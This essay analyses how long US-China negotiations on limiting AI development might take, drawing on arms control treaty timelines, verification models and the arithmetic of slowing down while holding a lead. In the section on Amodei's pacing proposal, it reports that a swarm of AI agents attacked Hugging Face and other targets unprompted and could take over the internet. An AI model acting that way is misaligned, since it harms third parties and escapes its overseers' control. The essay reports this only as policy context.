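If Washington asked Beijing to limit AI development, the two governments would have to finish negotiating before the American lead became too small to matter. Earlier agreements give a rough idea of how long that could take. Both counts of months in the table start from the first formal session on the subject or, for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), from the date the United States presented its first draft.

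| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | In force | Months to signature | Months to entry into force | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Nov. 12, 1921 | Feb. 6, 1922 | Aug. 17, 1923 | 3 | 21 | Britain in ships, the United States in capacity to build them |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Oct. 31, 1958 | Aug. 5, 1963 | Oct. 10, 1963 | 57 | 59 | United States |
| NPT | Aug. 17, 1965 | July 1, 1968 | Mar. 5, 1970 | 34 | 55 | The two superpowers, over everyone else |
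| SALT I | Nov. 17, 1969 | May 26, 1972 | Oct. 3, 1972 | 30 | 35 | Roughly level |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mar. 17, 1980 | Jan. 13, 1993 | Apr. 29, 1997 | 154 | 205 | Soviet Union, in stockpiles |
| INF Treaty | Nov. 30, 1981 | Dec. 8, 1987 | June 1, 1988 | 72 | 78 | Soviet Union, in missiles of this type |
| START I | June 29, 1982 | July 31, 1991 | Dec. 5, 1994 | 109 | 149 | Roughly level |
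| Montreal Protocol | Dec. 1, 1986 | Sept. 16, 1987 | Jan. 1, 1989 | 10 | 25 | Western Europe, in production |
| New START | May 19, 2009 | Apr. 8, 2010 | Feb. 5, 2011 | 11 | 21 | Roughly level |
| Iran nuclear deal | Oct. 15, 2013 | July 14, 2015 | Jan. 16, 2016 | 21 | 27 | The six powers facing Iran |

SALT I limited the superpowers' long-range nuclear missiles and missile defenses, the INF Treaty banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, and the two START treaties cut long-range weapons. The Montreal Protocol is an environmental treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Nobody signed the Iran deal, so the table gives the dates when negotiators concluded it and when it took effect.

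The median time to signature is 32 months, with a range of three months to almost 13 years. The median time until an agreement took effect is 45 months. If, as before, a lead shrinks by half a month each month and the leader needs to be six months ahead at the end, the leader would have to start 22 months ahead for talks of median length, and more than 28 months ahead for the lead to last until the agreement took effect.

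Even these figures understate how long agreements take to reach, because the table leaves out failed talks, such as the 41 months of negotiation over the Baruch Plan. Starting in 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact discussed troop cuts in central Europe for more than 15 years without reaching an agreement. Adding just four failed talks to the table, each counted as longer than any success, would raise the median time to signature to about 65 months.

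The length of a negotiation also depends on the starting date used. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* says that the United States proposed talks in December 1966 and that the Soviet Union equivocated until May 1968. SALT I took 65 months rather than 30 if counted from the proposal.

### Why the Washington treaty took three months

In 1921 Britain still had the largest navy, but the United States was building more capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) than anyone else and could best afford to continue. Britain had enormous war debts, and the Japanese navy took nearly a third of its country's budget. On the first day of the Washington Naval Conference, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 American capital ships, many of them still under construction. He named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return, and proposed that nobody build new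 capital ships for ten years.

The offer was generous, but the ships were worth less to Hughes than they looked, because Congress was reluctant to pay to finish them. Britain and Japan could not count on that reluctance, and if the talks failed, the United States only had to keep building.

Hughes proposed a ratio of 5:5:3 for the American, British and Japanese fleets, which was close enough to the existing balance that no country had to accept a drastic change. Japan wanted 70% of American tonnage and settled for 60% after the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their Pacific islands. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so Hughes knew Japan would accept 60% if he held out.

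Compliance was easy to check because shipyards built these huge vessels in the open over several years, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Spies and newspapers could follow the work, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The conference could not agree on limits for the total tonnage of cruisers and submarines, and naval competition soon shifted to cruisers.

The United States struck the unfinished battleship *Washington* from its navy list two days after signing the Washington Naval Treaty, and later sank it as a target. But ratification took another 18 months. The closest equivalent in AI would be an offer to cancel data centers already under construction. They are about as visible as battleships, though canceling them would not stop either country from using the chips it already had.

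### Why the INF Treaty took eight years

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit any Western European capital. The United States had no equivalent land-based missile in Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles starting in 1983 and to offer talks before then. When the talks opened, the United States was asking the Soviet Union to give up missiles it already had in exchange for the cancellation of a planned American deployment.

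Moscow hoped that protests in Western Europe would stop the deployment. They didn't, and the Soviet delegation walked out on November 23, 1983, as the first missiles arrived. A U.S. Department of Defense history records no INF negotiations in 1984, while deployment continued on schedule. Talks resumed in March 1985.

Moscow agreed in January 1985 to resume talks, before Belgium had received its missiles, and the Netherlands never received any. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) is therefore not quite right that the Soviets decided to return only after the last host country had accepted missiles on its soil. But the deployment did give Moscow something to gain from a deal, because some of the new missiles could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

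The INF Treaty still took another 33 months. ADST's *The INF Treaty Part II Moving from Arms Control to Arms Reduction* (2016), from a collection of diplomats' recollections, describes two main obstacles. The United States had no missiles to trade for the SS-20s in Soviet Asia, and Moscow feared that Washington would put obsolete Pershing I missiles in Germany back into service. Until early 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev also insisted on limits to American research on missile defense. In all, NATO took eight years to create its bargaining chip and trade it away, four years for each.

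Gorbachev's rise to power in March 1985 makes it hard to say how much the missiles contributed to the agreement. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Jane Vaynman's 2026 book, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible. The side with an AI lead can't control when such a change happens in China.

### Do agreements come with a lead or with parity?

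Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks superpower arms limitation had to wait for parity. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that the Soviets did not feel ready to discuss limits until they had caught up. SALT I fits this account. In 1964, when the United States was far ahead, it proposed freezing both sides' strategic forces, but the talks produced no agreement. By 1972, when the two countries signed SALT I, the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles and the United States had more warheads.

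Coe and Vaynman instead explain the same two cases by improvements in spy satellites. Between 1964 and 1972, satellites became good enough to count missile silos, so the superpowers could check compliance with SALT I without letting inspectors in. The superpowers also reached parity in those years, so SALT I can't show whether parity or satellites mattered more.

Countries have reached other agreements without parity. When Moscow signed the test ban in 1963, the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads. But the treaty let both countries continue testing underground, so it did not make the Soviet Union's inferior position permanent. The Washington treaty did put Japan in third place, and Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave. In exchange for sanctions relief, Iran accepted limits that the six powers negotiating with it did not, but most of those limits had expiration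 dates. A lead can therefore help produce an agreement, but the weaker side seems more willing to sign, and to stay, when the terms don't make its weakness permanent.

John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that governments negotiate arms control to gain an advantage as well as to promote stability and disarmament, and that President Nixon combined these purposes in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. If two states lead in different areas, each can try to limit the other's strengths. For example, the United States might want to cap Chinese electricity for data centers, while China might want to cap the performance of chips.

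Ferguson thinks China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to a preemptive American move. That may be good advice, but China may not follow it. By his own account, the Soviets were in the same position and chose to wait.

### Checking compliance without giving away secrets

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side gains a military advantage.

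Their model shows how much monitoring a deal needs. Suppose a state that has promised not to arm starts arming in secret. In each period this costs it *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. New weapons would be worth *G* more to the cheater than having no deal, while *S* is what the two sides together gain from the deal, all of which can go toward rewarding compliance. With a discount factor of δ, a deal can hold if

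δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

For example, let δ be 0.9, *S* be 1, *G* be 3 and *k* be 0.05. If cheating has a 10% chance of success in each period, the other side must detect at least 16% of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance of success rises to 30% and nothing else changes, it must detect at least 78%. A technology that lets a few months of secret work succeed therefore needs much closer monitoring than battleships did.

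A state may refuse to let others monitor it more closely. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had given up its banned weapons. Saddam Hussein feared that visits to his palaces would help the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had in fact penetrated the inspection teams.

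Negotiators can sometimes get around the problem of inspections. In the first round of INF talks, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and then realized that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round it proposed permanent access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing the design of others. American, British and Soviet diplomats had argued since 1958 about inspections for underground nuclear tests. In July 1963 they left underground tests out of the test ban and finished the text in ten days.

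The same division exists in AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) notes that a state can track a rival's investments in computing and electricity without the rival's help, but can't reliably learn what the computers are doing. A cap on new data centers could work much like the Washington treaty. A limit on training would be closer to the INF Treaty, because verifying it would require access to some of each country's most valuable secrets.

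### The wait after signing

The median wait between signature and entry into force was 13 months for the ten agreements in the table. The NPT needed ratification by 43 countries and the Chemical Weapons Convention by 65. START I had only two parties, but the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it, and the treaty could not take effect until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had joined.

Getting inspectors and equipment ready can take longer still. The United States set up an inspection agency for the INF Treaty in January 1988, and its teams began work in July. The United States and the Soviet Union then had three years to destroy their missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had inspectors in Iran, but Iran still needed several months to remove centrifuges and ship out uranium. If the leader's advantage disappears during this period, the follower can refuse to ratify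 or drag out the preparations.

### How long AI verification would take to build

Estimates depend on what inspectors would have to verify. Harack and colleagues think governments could already verify some agreements, such as pooling resources for a joint project. They don't think anyone can yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but expect this to be possible after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within "a few years". Verifying these rules would require special hardware in data centers and a facility that both sides trust, where they could run checks without exposing secrets. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years.

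Checking where chips are is easier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that the US government could implement in about a year to check the location, owner and use of exported chips, and suggests that they could also help monitor international agreements. But these methods would not cover chips that China makes itself.

Human inspectors could start sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as feasible today, though it takes a lot of labor and can't be continuous. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) find in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work need relatively little preparation. They can't predict how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal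 those people are. They think cheaters could probably get around monitoring devices on or near chips until researchers make substantial progress.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that a slowdown would require no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies and read their messages, code and computing records. This would expose trade secrets, but the article says states can already steal most of them.

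That proposal is very close to the "anytime, anywhere" inspections that the United States could not accept for itself. The country that is ahead would find it harder to accept because it has more secrets to lose. Whole-lab inspections would let Chinese officials legally see the methods Washington is trying to protect, which could shrink the American lead faster than distillation does. The technology may be ready, but it is hard to imagine either government agreeing without a serious scare.

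Less intrusive technology is still at an early stage. In August 2026, the engineering firm Amodo reported in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it was building a pilot system that reruns computations to check what a rack of Nvidia chips has done. The startup Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team try to defeat its devices. Both companies have a commercial interest in the field, and Amodo's pilot covers only one rack, while a data center can have hundreds of thousands of chips.

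### What makes talks shorter

A prepared draft helps negotiators reach agreement sooner. Hughes had one in 1921, and the New START negotiators could reuse definitions and inspection methods from START I. But SALT II took almost seven years even though it followed SALT I. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft for AI, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and track chips. Neither government has adopted it. The think tank IFP recommends a more modest start, in which the United States uses its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

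Preparing for talks also means deciding who negotiates. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that no single institution in either country clearly has the authority to evaluate frontier models. At least eight Chinese bodies have a stake in this. Talks could stall for months while each government works out its position.

Crises can greatly speed up agreement. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on reporting nuclear accidents, and it took effect a month later. They had earlier guidelines to build on, and the convention did not require anyone to give up a reactor. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union took eight months to agree on a hotline and nine to initial the test ban.

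*The Scramble Getting in Position to Pace the Frontier* expects a deal on superintelligence to come out of a similar emergency. Officials would spend two to four weeks reaching an interim deal with China that relies on spies, satellites and inspectors. That deal would allow about three months to build better verification and negotiate something durable. The essay estimates that fewer than 100 people now work full-time on AI verification, and suggests that an emergency could multiply that number by 100 to 1,000.

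The Iran nuclear talks are a precedent for an interim deal. Iran and six world powers agreed to freeze parts of Iran's nuclear program 40 days after formal talks began in 2013. But American and Iranian officials had already met secretly for months, and inspectors were already in place. The final deal took almost 20 more months. Three months therefore looks very short for reaching an AI agreement.

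Even agreements between only two parties can take years to reach. The INF Treaty took six years and START I took nine. An agreement between presidents avoids the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate, but the next president can abandon it just as easily, as President Trump did with the Iran deal less than three years after President Obama concluded it. Beijing would therefore have reason to give up less in exchange for such an agreement.

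AI could help with translation, comparing drafts and finding loopholes. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could also use AI to search company records for violations, although the inspected country would have to trust that the model would not leak them. Faster drafting would have saved little time in the INF talks, because the delegations did not meet for almost 16 months.

### What fits into 6, 12 or 24 months

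The next table compares the ten agreements with three possible windows. The last column is a judgment based on the verification estimates above.

| Window | Signed in time | In force in time | AI agreements that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 of 10 | None | Incident reporting, or a temporary halt to new data centers that satellites can check |
| 12 months | 3 of 10 | None | Checks on the location of exported chips, or inspections of declared data centers |
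| 24 months | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | A lasting cap on data center capacity, with inspectors |

Even the simplest agreements in the table could take longer than the times listed. The United States and China took more than two years after their first AI talks in Geneva to agree to set up an incident channel, which involves no inspectors or ratification.

Verified limits on training can't be reached within any of these windows if work on verification starts only when the talks do. If the technology takes five years to build, a government that wanted to use a 24-month window would have to start building it three years before the window opened. Otherwise, each side would have to agree to let the other's inspectors into its AI companies.

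## Slowing down to negotiate while holding a lead

Talks with China over limits on AI would probably last a year or more, and the United States would have to decide what its own companies do in the meantime. If they keep racing, the country keeps its lead, but it builds the systems it calls dangerous and gives Beijing more reason for alarm. If they slow down, American talk of restraint becomes easier to believe because the country is giving up some of its lead, but that lead was supposed to bring Beijing to an agreement.

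### What a slowdown costs

Let *L* be the starting lead in months and *N* the length of the talks. The leader moves at speed *s* and the follower at speed *f*, where 1 is the normal pace of frontier progress. When the talks end, the leader has

lead left = *L* + *sN* − *fN*.

The gap closes by *f* − *s* each month, which is the *c* of the inequality used earlier.

The United States currently leads by roughly seven months. If it halved its speed during 12 months of talks while China continued at full speed, its lead would shrink to one month. If China also slowed, to three-quarters speed, because it had less to copy, the lead would be four months. If the United States stopped completely and China didn't slow at all, the United States would end up five months behind.

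China's speed depends partly on American speed. Suppose a share *d* of Chinese progress relies on new American work and the rest would happen anyway. Then *f* = 1 − *d*(1 − *s*), and the remaining lead is *L* − (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)*N*. The table shows how much of a seven-month lead remains after 12 months for different values of *d*.

| American speed | China doesn't depend on American work | Half of Chinese progress depends on it | All of it does |
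|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Three-quarters | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Half | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Stopped | −5 | 1 | 7 |

Nobody has measured *d*. IFP's estimate that distillation removes half of the American lead is of a different quantity, but it suggests that *d* is well above zero. The table also oversimplifies timing. Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models for some months after a slowdown began, so they would slow down later. On the other hand, a follower that catches up has nothing left to copy. If China caught up after seven months and then fell to half speed, it would finish the year two and a half months ahead instead of five.

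The United States could slow down only a little during long talks. If it wanted three months of its lead left after a year of talks, and China kept going at full speed, the United States couldn't drop below two-thirds of full speed. If the talks took 32 months, the median time to signature for the arms control agreements above, it couldn't drop below seven-eighths.

### How fast China is moving now

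Chinese companies were already slowing in late 2026, although American companies had not asked Beijing for anything in return. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American safeguards against distillation were working better. A source estimated that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027, about a year after K3. If K4 improved on K3 by no more than K3 improved on its predecessor, Moonshot would be moving at about half its usual speed.

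Other evidence suggests a smaller drop. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in the meantime, and says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times its size. The lead is measured against the fastest Chinese company, and Moonshot is unusually dependent on rented foreign chips. Paul Triolo told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centers than other Chinese developers do. Several of the others train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

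An American slowdown would delay Chinese companies' refinement of their models, but not the large training runs behind their flagships. Kyle Chan told VOA that measures against distillation mainly affect refinement between flagships, whereas limits on rented computing power affect the large training runs. If American companies released fewer new models, Chinese companies would have less to distill, but their large training runs would still depend on chips. The new chip rule has also barely begun to take effect, since data center operators that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue.

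### Restricting inputs or delaying releases

The December 2026 ChinaTalk article that supplied the drafting estimates was written to find out what Chinese companies would do if American ones slowed down. The AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, and Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought had each described how the United States might pace, meaning slow the growth of capabilities without stopping it. IFP had estimated what distillation was worth to China. According to ChinaTalk, nobody had combined the two lines of work.

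The first report from Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, was *AI 2027*, which he described to Lawfare as a forecast that goes through one possible future month by month. The follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, offers a plan rather than a prediction, as its subtitle suggests. A plan can be based on Beijing cooperating, but an estimate of the remaining lead has to allow for the possibility that it won't.

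ChinaTalk's first scenario restricts what companies may use to build AI, for instance by limiting their computing power or their use of AI to automate AI research. The article concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing power loses less ground than one might expect. At IFP's figure of 3.25 months per doubling, American companies would eventually lose a little over three months of lead if they gave up half their computing power. They would lose six and a half months if they gave up three-quarters, which is nearly the whole lead if drafting still gains China as many months as before.

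That calculation doesn't cover a limit on automated research. If AI has begun to multiply the speed of research, a country that gave up this extra speed while its rival kept it could lose ground much faster than the old relationship between computing power and capability implies.

In the second scenario, companies keep building at full speed but hold new models back longer for testing. Suppose drafting is worth six months to China and American companies hold their models for an extra six months. Chinese companies then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between each side's best models may hardly change. ChinaTalk argues that such delays would probably preserve the true gap and might even widen it. American companies would lose revenue, but according to ChinaTalk, probably not all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

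Delaying releases is the smaller sacrifice, but it is much less useful for negotiating. Beijing sees mostly released models, so the lead would look smaller to it just as the talks began. Capabilities would also keep growing inside the companies, so Washington couldn't honestly describe the delay as restraint. And testing before release does little to prevent accidents during development.

ChinaTalk acknowledges that nobody knows what pacing would look like and that every version has disadvantages. Its argument also depends on an estimate of drafting that could change quickly, since even Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around its new safeguards. Still, the article makes a good case against the common assumption that China would carry on at the same speed. The article takes this as a reason for the United States to regulate without waiting for an agreement with China. Many safety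 rules would hardly slow anyone down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists the typical demands in current safety bills, such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure, and calls them relatively cheap.

### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

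His September essay proposes three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The purpose of pacing is to gain time for safety work, and he says it doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

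Delaying for an extra year could use up most or all of a seven-month lead. If China didn't slow at all, each month of delay would shorten the lead by a month, so a year's delay would leave the United States five months behind. If half of Chinese progress depended on American work, a year's delay would leave a one-month lead, and two years' delay would put the United States five months behind. Amodei's higher figure therefore requires either a longer lead or for China to slow down too.

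He accepts a limit of this kind. In Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he argues that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own, because slowing by more than that lead would let Chinese projects move ahead and create a serious security risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* likewise reports his view that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake. He would pair a slowdown with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against theft and distillation, which he believes could widen the lead over the next three to five years. In the formula, the controls lower *f*, which allows the United States a lower *s*.

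In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei turned some of this into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

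The speed limit is a mandatory waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days, compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law, and that it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

We can estimate the most that such a wait would shrink the lead. Assume that a company produces a new frontier model every 120 days and that all progress stops during the wait. A 14-day wait would reduce its speed to 90% of normal, a 60-day wait to 67% and a 90-day wait to 57%. After a year, with China at full speed, a seven-month American lead would fall to 5.7, 3 or 1.9 months. If half of Chinese progress depended on American work, the lead would fall to 6.4, 5 or 4.4 months. The losses would be smaller in practice,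 because researchers could continue working with the older model while they waited. Amodei's proposal for the law thus seems compatible with his condition about China for a year or so, but not indefinitely.

Because other American companies can keep training, Anthropic's delay should have little effect on the American lead and gives Washington little to bargain with. Anthropic has also already delayed its training, so American negotiators cannot offer Beijing that delay in exchange for concessions.

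### Refusals in Washington and Beijing

Trump dismissed the calls to slow down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, the public radio station WYSO reported in September. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the AI writer Alberto wrote that a slowdown would need both Trump and Xi to agree, and he took their responses to mean that it wouldn't happen.

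That conclusion may be premature. Beijing was reacting to an essay by the head of an American company, and the American president had rejected the same essay. Neither government has refused a formal proposal from the other for a mutual slowdown. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urged the two governments to discuss pacing at their September dialogue, starting with a shared definition of urgent safety concerns. That month's meetings produced the incident channel.

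Several critics think Amodei's condition defeats his own third step. In WYSO's report, Lizzi Lee says the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants help with frontier AI safety while restricting China's access to the necessary computing power. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that China can hardly be expected to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger", and suggests talking about what both countries stand to lose. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. He also asks why anyone should expect the United States to remain in control of AI powerful enough to make every other source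 of national strength irrelevant.

The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, particularly if the question is whether China would go on to push the frontier by itself, so worries about China don't justify ruling out a pause. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Chinese officials might reasonably want to know that too, since the two essays don't make clear whether Amodei would accept a verified mutual pause.

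Chip controls make it easier for the United States to slow down, but they also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. Amodei's condition therefore makes the most sense if the United States expects to do most of the slowing by itself. If it wants China to sign limits on development, it will probably have to offer relief from the chip controls at some point.

### When a larger lead buys more caution

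A lead gives the leader time for safety work, but the leader has to choose to use it that way. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team in the model picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. A higher level slows the team down. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, and at its maximum of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

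With two teams that know each other's abilities, we can work out how careful the leader can afford to be. Call its lead Δ, measured so that a team that drops all safety work gains 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of *x*, the follower can overtake it only by going just below *x* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *x* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *x*(1 − *e*). The follower holds back as long as

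*x* ≤ Δ/*e*.

If dropping all safety work would speed up a project by 12 months, a seven-month lead is a Δ of 0.58. The leader can then maintain a safety level of 58% and still win if enmity is at its maximum, or 100% if enmity is 0.5. A slowdown that cut the lead to four months would lower these safety levels to 33% and 67%.

A larger lead therefore lets the leader be more cautious, but only until Δ equals *e*. Extending the lead can also leave less room for caution if doing so makes the two sides more hostile. For example, if the leader extends its lead from five months to seven through measures that raise *e* from 0.5 to 1, the safety level it can maintain falls from 83% to 58%.

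Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were also surprised to find that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This is a problem for a leader that wants leverage, because it has to show the follower how far ahead it is.

The model measures a company's lead over its nearest competitor, which for an American company is another American company. Being seven months ahead of China doesn't let Anthropic be careful if OpenAI is a few weeks behind. This is the best argument for Amodei's second step, since an agreement among American companies could turn the national lead into time for safety work. He notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

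*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models the same trade-off between safety and speed in technology races between states. The leader also has to consider how careful the follower will be, and a bigger lead can make the follower more reckless. Suppose, as an invented example, that winning is worth 1 to the follower, losing 0.2 and a disaster 0, and that a reckless winner has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. In a close race, the follower might win 45% of the time by being careful and 55% by being reckless. Being careful is then worth 0.56 and being reckless 0.475, so it stays careful. If it is far behind and those chances fall to 5% and 25%, being careful is worth 0.24 and being reckless 0.325, so it gambles. A lead of 12 months might be just large enough to provoke this gamble, while an extremely large lead would make it harmless because the follower would almost never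 win.

### Three ways to run the talks

If Washington decided it wanted limits on AI development, it could race while negotiating, slow down first, or slow down on condition that China does the same by a deadline.

Racing preserves the lead, and if chip controls held China to three-quarters speed, a seven-month lead would grow to ten months in a year. Racing is the best choice for a government that mainly fears being overtaken. But it provides no extra time for safety work, and Amodei's 6 to 12 months is less time than most past arms control talks took. The bargaining model also suggests that a follower has more reason to resort to sabotage when it sees its position rapidly getting worse.

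Slowing down first is the clearest signal of good faith. If the United States worked at half speed for a year, it would end up between one and four months ahead, depending on how much China relies on American work. Slowing down also rewards China for waiting, because each month Beijing delays its answer brings it closer to parity. It is therefore a poor way to get an agreement, though it can still be right for safety. A company that doubts it can control its next model should not build it, no matter how close the follower is, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

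A conditional slowdown limits the loss. Six months at half speed would reduce a seven-month lead to four months if China ignored the offer, and to five and a half if half of China's progress depended on American work. If China matched the slowdown from the start, the lead would stay at seven months and both countries would gain three months for safety work. A conditional slowdown looks like the best of the three options for a government that wants a settlement, but only if it asks for something Beijing can do and Washington can check before the deadline. A halt to new data centers would qualify because satellites can detect construction, but a limit on training would not.

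China would still need a reason to match the slowdown. By refusing, it could gain up to three months on the United States, so Washington would have to offer it something worth more, such as access to chips, or convince it that the danger is real. A shorter trial would give China less to gain by refusing. Two months at half speed would shorten the US lead by at most one month.

The deadline also works only if Beijing believes both halves of the offer. Beijing would readily believe that American companies would speed up again if it refused, since the president and most investors want them to. The promise to stay slow if China complied is harder to believe because the White House opposes slowing down at all. Congress could make that promise more believable by writing the condition into law, for example by setting Amodei's waiting period at 14 days and lengthening it to 60 only once China had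 adopted the same rule. But satellite images can't show whether a company is waiting, so each country would need to let the other's inspectors into its AI companies, or find evaluators whom both governments trust.
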